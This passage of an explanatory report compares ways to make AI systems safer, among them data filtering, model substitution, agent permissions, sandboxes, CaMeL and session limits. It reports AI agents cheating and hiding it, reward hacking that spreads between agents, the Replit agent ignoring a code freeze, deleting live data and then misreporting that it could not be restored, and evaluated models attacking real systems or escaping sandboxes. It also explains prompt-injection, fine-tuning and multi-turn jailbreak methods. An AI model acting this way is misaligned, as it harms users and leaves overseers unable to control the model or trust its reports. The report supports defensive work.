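Filtering the training data limits only what is stored in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their input, for instance through a search tool. A company that filters the training data and then gives the model unrestricted web access therefore undoes part of the protection. The experiment's models were also small by current standards. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which the filter has to leave in for the model to be useful to biologists.

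A newer method aims to keep the knowledge available to people who need it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research on confining dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, to separate modules within a model that the developer can switch on or off. If the separation holds, a company could offer the virology module to a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. The hazard would still exist on the company's computers, so for the public, switching the module off would work like removing a permission.

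### Why filtering suits some faults better than others

The contrast that Ziosi and colleagues drew between technical knowledge and toxicity plausibly arises because toxicity requires much less specialized information. Expertise in a dangerous field consists of many separate facts and procedures, most of them rare in ordinary text. A filter can remove enough of them to leave a substantial gap, which an attacker has to fill fact by fact. A model that can process ordinary language already has nearly everything it needs to produce insults, and a few examples in a conversation could supply the rest.

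Filtering toxic text out of training data may make a later fix harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on data containing different amounts of toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic before any treatment, but it also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxic output easier to suppress afterwards. After suppression, these models had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability. The experiment used only small models and particular suppression methods, so it doesn't justify adding toxic text to every training set. It does suggest that developers shouldn't assume they can eliminate a behaviour by filtering out examples of it.

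This limits what elimination can do about many of the faults that embarrass companies in public. A chatbot that flatters, insults or invents a price is misusing ordinary language, so developers can't prevent these faults by filtering specialist text out of the training data. They have to change how the model tends to use abilities it will keep.

### Choosing another model

An operator that doesn't train its own models can still replace the one it uses, which is the simplest form of substitution. Published comparisons show how much difference this can make. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each model cheated.

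*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
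| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Few of the training experiments on a single model achieved a reduction that large. An operator whose agent cheats in half its runs could gain far more by switching models than by improving the system prompt.

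The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the small differences in the table cannot reliably rank the best few models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them the way Anthropic trained on its honeypots. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

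Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and the earlier Opus 5 in 14.1%, so an operator who rolled back to Opus 5 because of an unrelated fault in the newer version would probably get more cheating. A known substitute is safer than an unknown one only if someone has checked it for more than the fault that prompted the rollback.

Models that do well on one hazard can do badly on another. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests, although several of them cheated fairly often. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An operator whose agent reads strangers' emails might sensibly prefer a different model from an operator whose agent works on internal code.

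Substitution can also help against hostile users. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the weakest. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once against the strongest model and 70% against the weakest. Neither model would withstand unlimited attempts, but the stronger one would take an attacker much longer to break.

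### How company changes a model's behaviour

An agent's cheating rate may also depend on what the agents around it do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

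The effect also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These percentages cannot be combined with Gray Swan's because the tasks and some of the conditions differed. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in Gray Swan's tests may or may not resist a bad example better than its rivals. But the results do show that when a model tested alone has a low cheating rate, the rate is low partly because the model is alone. A company that replaces a model in a team of agents needs to test the whole team, including what happens after one member cheats. It could also keep rejected work out of the shared record so that other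 agents never see it.

### Once the weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so the retraining tested in the unlearning experiments is also available to ordinary users. Safety training does not hold up well under retraining. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained only a small number of added weights, using one GPU and a budget below $200. This reduced the model's refusal rate for harmful requests to about 1% on two benchmarks, while preserving its general abilities.

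Such attacks have probably become cheaper since 2023 as computing costs have fallen. Better safety training of the kind Kutasov and colleagues describe might resist them somewhat longer. That training made the model behave better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test whether it withstands deliberate retraining, which is a separate property.

Filtering the training data is the best protection available for public weights, because anyone who downloads the model has to supply the missing knowledge. Modules would help if the developer deleted the dangerous ones before publication. If the developer only switched them off, a user could presumably switch them on again.

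Substitution is also much less effective for open-weight models. A developer can replace a hosted model for everyone at once, but can only publish a better version of an open-weight model and hope that people use it. Careful operators will upgrade, but anyone who wants the old fault can keep using the old version.

Public weights make fixes easier to check. Outside researchers need to retrain a model to find out whether unlearning erased anything, and few companies allow that with their best hosted models. A company could get the same information about a closed model by letting trusted testers retrain it.

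### Elimination, substitution or a learned rule

Retraining's rank in the hierarchy depends on what the training leaves in the model and on whether the model has to apply what it learned each time.

| Change to the model | Acts as | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model without specialist dangerous text | Elimination of the stored knowledge | The model can still use information it receives from outside |
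| Moving to a model with fewer measured failures | Substitution | The new model may be worse on another hazard |
| Training that also improves behaviour on separate audits | Substitution | The audits cover only some situations |
| Fine-tuning on cases like the failure | Learned rule | It may not apply in unfamiliar situations |
| Unlearning | Learned rule, or a lock on the knowledge | A little further training can undo it |
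| Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning | No control of the hazard | It hides the behaviour from monitors |

A learned rule is close to an administrative control, because the model still has the capability and must apply the rule to each request. The rule can be more dependable than an instruction in the system prompt, since a user cannot override training just by asking the model to ignore it.

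Substitution and a learned rule are not sharply distinct, because all trained behaviour depends on the model in some way. In practice, they differ in how far the improvement extends beyond the training examples. Removing the cause of a fault from the training process, as OpenAI did with a faulty reward, is more likely to work in unfamiliar situations than adding examples of the right answer. The developer still needs to check the result with an audit that differs from the training, and loses that evidence if it later trains on the audit.

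A company can eliminate only a few faults in the strict sense, and only when it trains its next model. A deployed chatbot that has begun giving out dangerous instructions needs a fix sooner. Narrow fine-tuning can serve as a stopgap, provided that the company keeps the original test results and does not treat the improved score as proof that the fault is gone.

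## Instructions, permissions and isolation for AI agents

Retraining changes what a model tends to do, but a company that runs an AI agent can also change what the agent is able to do. An agent is a language model, which only produces text, connected to software that turns some of that text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. A tool might read a file, query a database or send an email.

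An operator can therefore prevent the same harm either by telling the model not to take an action or by setting up the software so that the action is impossible. Comparing the two is the clearest test of whether engineering controls are more reliable than administrative ones.

### Permissions, sandboxes and approval

An agent's permissions can allow one use of a tool and rule out another, so the agent might be able to read a calendar but not change it. Some agents can create other agents to help them. Reid and colleagues advise generally giving the new agents only some of the first agent's permissions.

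A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. An agent inside it can run programs and delete files without affecting anything outside, as long as the isolation holds. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

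With human approval, the agent pauses before an action and asks a person to allow it. This is an administrative control rather than an engineering control, even though software enforces the pause, because the protection comes from the person's judgement. It therefore has the "decision-to-use" weakness found in the needle studies.

### An email assistant with and without the power to send

Suppose an assistant reads its user's email, and a stranger sends a message containing hidden instructions to forward the user's tax return. The operator could guard against this in several ways.

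| Arrangement | What has to work | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt forbids forwarding files | The model follows the rule and not the stranger | Almost none |
| The assistant asks before each message | The user reads the request and notices the problem | Frequent interruptions |
| The assistant can write only to approved addresses | The software checks the address, and the list is sound | An extra step for each new contact |
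| The assistant can write drafts but not send them | The software has no send function, and the user checks each draft | The user sends every message |
| The assistant can only read | The software has no function for writing or sending | The user writes every reply |

The model reads the operator's rule and the stranger's text together, and nothing outside the model checks which one it follows. If the assistant cannot send email, the stranger may still fool the model into trying to forward the tax return, but the attempt will fail however persuasive the text is.

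An assistant that can no longer send messages can still do harm. It could give the user a misleading summary of the stranger's message. If it can share documents or open web pages, the tax return might also leak that way. The operator has to think of each route and close it, whereas a broadly worded instruction could cover routes that nobody anticipated, so the instruction is worth keeping even after the operator removes the permission.

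### Fixing the plan before reading outside text

Some agents need a risky tool to do their job, such as an assistant that has to send email to answer customers. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design called CaMeL that lets an agent keep such tools but limits what outside text can make it do with them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and tests its limits.

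Suppose a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each action against the operator's policies. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

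CaMeL guarantees that text in the notes cannot add a step to the program. If the program already contains a choice between two actions, the notes may affect which one the agent takes. They can also corrupt the summary, so the colleague might receive false information. The policies are meant to stop data from reaching the wrong people, but someone has to write them correctly.

CaMeL was much more secure than Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in completed tasks with CaMeL as comparatively modest.

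Later tests found larger drops in task completion. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences on five models, using an attacker that revised its attempts over six rounds. They judged CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave teams of agents 112 professional tasks. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

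One reason for this drawback is that the planning model writes its program before it sees any data, so it must know in advance what form the data will take. Some requests also don't specify the actions to take. If a user says "do everything on my to-do list", the agent cannot know what to plan until it reads the list, which an attacker may have edited.

Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests were the most dangerous. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. Three other defences that restrict an agent's actions kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. On many open-ended tasks, two of these defences allowed the agent only to read, so it was safer partly because it could not complete the task.

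A less disruptive restriction may be enough for some products. Progent, which limits an agent to the tools that the user's request seems to need, reduced the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every static attack. This supports ranking restrictions above filters, though the attacker had only six rounds.

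### A guarantee that ends at the next agent

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but companies increasingly use teams in which one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail in such a team even when CaMeL protects every agent. The first agent treats text from a database as untrusted. If it includes that text in its request to a second agent, the second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. In their demonstration, a planted instruction caused the last agent in a team to email job applicants' details to an outside address.

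In one study, researchers sent instructions and data between agents separately and used software to keep untrusted data out of the instructions. They tested this defense with 949 planted attacks on each of five models.

| Model | Attack success with no protection | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
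| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL on each agent, every successful attack crossed from one agent to another in this way. Extending the protection across agents reduced the completion rate for professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

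GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attack attempts without any protection, but this does not show that a good enough model can do without CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive ones might succeed. Even for the fixed attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. The main evidence for CaMeL is the argument that outside text cannot reach the planning model, however cleverly an attacker words it. That argument holds only for the system it describes, so an operator who adds another agent has to check it again.

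### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business-software community. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, a standard precaution called a code freeze. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code, and when some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on the live data. It could do this because the app used one database for both development and production (the version customers rely on). SaaStr had assumed that each had its own database.

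The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). A backup helps only if the customer knows it exists, and the agent's false answer nearly stopped Lemkin from using this one.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible", in a post that NDTV dates to 20 July. According to SaaStr, within 72 hours of the problem Masad had announced separate development and production databases, an easier way to restore lost data and a mode in which the agent could only discuss plans. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the company first released the separate databases in beta.

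Separating the databases was an engineering control. It did not rely on the model to follow instructions, as another warning would have, and the model had already ignored eleven warnings. The separation is still in place more than a year later. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can view live data only through a read-only copy.

The separation still has gaps. When a customer publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. It flags changes that could delete data and asks the customer to approve them, so the last safeguard is again a person's decision. Some older apps that customers had copied from one another also kept sharing a database until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026, almost 11 months after the deletion.

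SaaStr pointed out that Replit had not solved the problem of enforcing a code freeze. The planning mode let customers talk to the agent safely, but only if they chose to use it. Replit had limited the damage the agent could do when it ignored instructions, but had not made it follow them.

### Models that were supposed to be offline

A company can also believe it has a barrier when it does not. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The four incidents involved four models and seven test runs.

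In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its products, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, had misunderstood each other.

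The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. One model published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In four runs, another model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, gaining access to live data. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had not noticed either, and began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Its first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of records containing the fourth incident, which dated from January. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

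Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had also found faults in the models, which had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

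The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for tests, because the same partner had built all four tests. The open connection and the models' faults are compatible explanations. The connection gave the models a route to real systems, and the faults help explain why they kept going. Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents, whatever was wrong with the models.

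Anthropic had not given the models a relevant instruction, so the incidents do not show an instruction failing where a barrier would have worked. It had told them that they had no internet access, but this was a false description of the test, not a rule, and none of the prompts limited where they could search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its confidence in that layer may have made the others seem unnecessary.

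Anthropic paused the tests and then asked its partners to adopt new practices, which it also follows itself:

- Run tests in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision.
- Check that the task is possible, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't.
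- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes beyond those limits.

Reid and colleagues call the checking of controls "assurance". In the print shop, this would mean testing whether the hood still draws off fumes. Misconfiguration does not seem to be rare. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found several more sandboxes with configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

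Newer models reduced the danger but did not remove it. In a simulated version of the worst incident, two of them took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5. A monitor looking for sabotage and reckless behaviour in written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught such behaviour in the company's tests.

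Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail. In the case that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Checking the configuration is not enough for a highly capable agent, because the sandbox has to withstand something more like a hostile user than a passive hazard such as fumes.

### Approval prompts that people click through

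Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

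Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Even so, the decline is what we would expect if people stop reading repeated requests.

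Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, uses a classifier to block actions it flags as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so human approval would have added very little.

The company had an interest in these results because it was making auto mode the default. The classifier also did somewhat worse on harmful actions that Claude had attempted in real work, missing 17% of them, though the sample contained only 52 actions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that people tire of confirming actions but wanted more independent evidence that the replacement was safe. He would rather find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

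Approval may work better when agents ask for it less often. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of requests to approve individual actions. Some probably rejected plans over taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that users were reading the plans. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An operator could require approval only for those changes and use permissions to block actions the agent never needs.

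## Session limits in deployed chatbots

Operators can make an AI agent safer by removing a permission, but a chatbot that only talks has few permissions to remove. Its maker can instead impose a session limit, often counted in turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it.

The best-documented session limit is the one Microsoft put on Bing Chat, its search engine's chatbot, which used OpenAI technology. Microsoft demonstrated the chatbot on 7 February 2023, and early testers soon published disturbing conversations with it. According to Fortune (2023), it insisted that the year was 2022 and told testers who corrected it to change their attitude. In a two-hour conversation, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that his spouse did not love him. *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (Axios, 2023) reported that Roose decided the chatbot was "not ready for human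 contact".

About a week after the launch, Microsoft wrote in a post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. It explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The second problem depends more on what the user writes than on how much, although Microsoft thought it took a lot of prompting.

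On 17 February, Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, as OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported the same day. Users had to clear the conversation and start afresh after each session. In the announcement, also part of its *The new Bing & Edge* series, Microsoft reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, which suggested that few people would notice the caps.

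Many users did notice, and asked for longer chats. Microsoft raised the cap four days later, on a date given by Comeau (2023), in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*. In Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* post about the increase, the company promised to go further. It also admitted that internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions. The main steps were:

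| Date | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February 2023 | 6 | 60 |
| Early March 2023 | 8 | 100 |
| Late March 2023 | 20 | 200 |
| June 2023 | 30 | 300 |

The increase to 8 turns came with a more lasting repair. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* describes a new tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's messages, search results and its own earlier replies, which directly addressed the first cause Microsoft had given. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reported the rise to 20 turns, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported the next increase, to 30.

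A cap of 20 was above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first seen trouble, so from late March the company was relying mostly on its other changes. The tagging probably helped, but the announcements included no figures comparing long conversations before and after it.

### How the Bing cap ended

By September 2023, the cap served a different purpose. OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, as writing, "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously." He described the limit as mostly a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation when the topic changed. Detecting topic changes automatically would have required an extra call to the model, which would have slowed replies.

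*The new Bing* (Microsoft, 2023), last updated that April, still gives the original reason for the turn limit, which was to address "conversational drift", and adds that Microsoft was evaluating other approaches. Microsoft (2024) repeated this almost word for word in the version it published the following February.

Microsoft removed the limits in stages. In January 2024, it lifted the daily limit for free users of the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, according to *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (MSPoweruser, 2024). On 2 April, it removed both the daily and the per-conversation limits for business customers and gave them priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. It presented the change as an upgrade and did not mention drift. Some business customers still ran into a limit the next month, as the forum thread *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new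 chat* (Zhamatix, 2024) shows.

The free version seems to have kept its session cap until about October 2024. In *Copilot*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, the user Chobitsu (2024) mentions that a recent update had removed the cap. Chobitsu then continued one conversation for roughly 10,000 messages, until Copilot stopped accepting more. Because this is one user's account, the date is approximate and Microsoft's reason for removing the cap is unclear.

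Microsoft introduced the limit in response to a handful of bad conversations, and it lasted more than 13 months for business customers and about 20 for free users. Microsoft published no expiry date and named nobody as responsible for ending the cap, so it fails the first two of the four questions about stopgaps. It does better on the other two, because work on a replacement began within weeks and the 5-turn cap hurt Microsoft by annoying people it wanted to attract to its search engine. The company loosened the cap in four days. At 30 turns it bothered almost nobody, and it stayed for at least another ten months.

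Copilot's current safeguards depend less on length. Microsoft (2026) lists no turn limit in its description of the consumer product dated 10 November 2026. Copilot may remind people to take a break after a long continuous conversation. Classifiers also check for signs that a user may be suicidal. If they find any, Copilot leaves the conversation and gives details of crisis services. Unlike a turn limit, this safeguard can act on the first message.

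### Why length matters

With each new message, Bing sent the model the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the standing instructions and any search results. The instructions stayed the same length while the conversation grew.

If the system prompt has 1,000 words and each turn adds 250, the instructions make up half of the text after 4 turns and less than 4% after 100. These shares show how much other text can also affect the model's output, but they don't measure the influence of the instructions, because a model does not give every word equal weight.

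*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research on this competition. In one study it covers, Li and colleagues (2024) found that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of its input, shifts away from the system prompt as other text accumulates. This explanation is plausible but not established. Other studies in the review found that models followed instructions less well as conversations grew, and eventually returned to their default way of responding.

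The model's own earlier replies are also part of the text from which it produces each new reply, so once it has partly given in to a request, it may be more likely to give in further.

If accumulated text causes the problem, clearing it removes the cause, at least until the user builds it up again. That explains why Microsoft made users start a new chat after the fifth turn instead of making them wait.

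### Refusals under sustained pressure

Most safety tests use one message or a short exchange. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed conversations for up to 51 replies. They gave three open-weight models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

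For the first six replies, the researchers had each side of the conversation produce two alternatives at every step and explored every resulting path. They repeated this ten times for each combination of model and request. For the longer conversations, they sampled 2,500 individual paths per combination.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
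| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Microsoft's second cap would have ended these conversations at the sixth reply, after two-thirds to three-quarters of the total decline had happened. The decline began at about the second reply, so a cap short enough to prevent it would barely allow a conversation.

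The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of conversation length from that of user pressure, because every simulated user kept pursuing a harmful aim. Salmani and Lewis offer some evidence that the conversation history itself matters. Later in the conversations, the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse, so the harmfulness of the latest message could not explain the decline. But they acknowledge that a user can pursue a harmful aim indirectly through messages that look harmless. The models were also fairly small, and only one automated classifier judged the replies.

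### Long conversations without an attacker

A model can drift in ordinary conversations too, depending on the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model's internal activity moved from the pattern typical of a helpful assistant. Another model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject. The tested model stayed close to the assistant pattern when the user wanted help with code or writing. It moved much further when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI is self-aware, although nobody was attempting a jailbreak.

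The same turn limit for every conversation suits this pattern poorly. It interrupts the programmer, whose conversation is fairly safe, and may still let a conversation with someone in distress run too long.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations as agents in very long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a session with a summary, did not reliably remove the drift. A single reminder of the intended role largely restored the tone. However, it was no better than a similarly structured text without that role at getting models to follow unfamiliar formatting rules again, so a reminder may not repair everything that a long session weakens.

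The effect of conversation length depends on the model and the kind of conversation. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested how truthfully models answered factual questions during different kinds of conversation. When the conversation contained misleading material, Qwen2.5 became less accurate as it went on and less likely to say that it did not know. Phi-4 became more accurate with length in every condition. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models became worse at staying in an assigned role over long dialogues and, in conversations focused on the role, more likely to refuse harmless requests. An operator therefore needs to test its own model on the conversations its users have before setting a turn limit.

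### Repairing the model instead of capping the conversation

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation with ChatGPT gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages.

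The company set out to make the model itself more reliable in long sessions rather than impose a turn limit. It already suggested that users take a break during very long sessions. A turn limit could have cut someone off in the middle of a crisis.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The models should be more reliable in ordinary conversations. But OpenAI built the test, and even a small failure rate matters when about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

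OpenAI then turned to risks that develop across separate chats. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They might have helped the 16-year-old whose exchanges with ChatGPT were spread over many chats.

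In OpenAI's tests, the same round of updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. The announcement gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave a 40% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%.

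### Short attacks and fresh starts

Even a strict session limit allows short attacks. Salmani and Lewis mention an earlier automated method, designed to steer a model step by step towards a forbidden answer, that succeeded on most tasks in fewer than five turns. Those attacks would have fitted within Bing's tightest cap, as would any jailbreak that needs only one message.

An attacker who runs out of turns can also start a new session. Bing's first limits allowed ten full sessions a day, and clearing the conversation removed the model's earlier refusals. The daily cap was a more serious obstacle than the session limit for someone refining one request over many attempts.

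Users can also carry the old conversation into the new one. In the forum thread about Copilot's limit, one reply recommends asking Copilot for a summary and pasting it into a new chat. People who follow this advice just want to finish their work, much like the chainsaw users who took off the guard. The results on compaction suggest that a summary may carry over some of the drift, although that experiment tested summaries made by software within a session. Memory features can also carry some information over automatically. Copilot, for instance, can store facts that a user asks it to remember and use them in later chats.

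A daily time limit is harder to avoid because starting a new chat does not reset it. It also limits total exposure, including the time a user spends becoming attached to a chatbot that never breaks a rule. Users can still avoid the limit by opening a second account or switching to a rival service.

### Character.AI's closure to minors

Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, used a daily time limit as a step toward a stronger measure. The company was facing a wrongful-death lawsuit over an adolescent who died by suicide after reportedly forming a months-long emotional attachment to one of its chatbots, according to Salmani and Lewis. In late 2024, it announced a notice that would appear after an hour-long session.

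On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower that limit over the following weeks. The company cited questions from regulators and others about how open-ended chat affects teenagers even when content controls work perfectly. If the harm comes from a teenager's relationship with the chatbot and not from particular replies, filtering or retraining against bad replies can't remove it.

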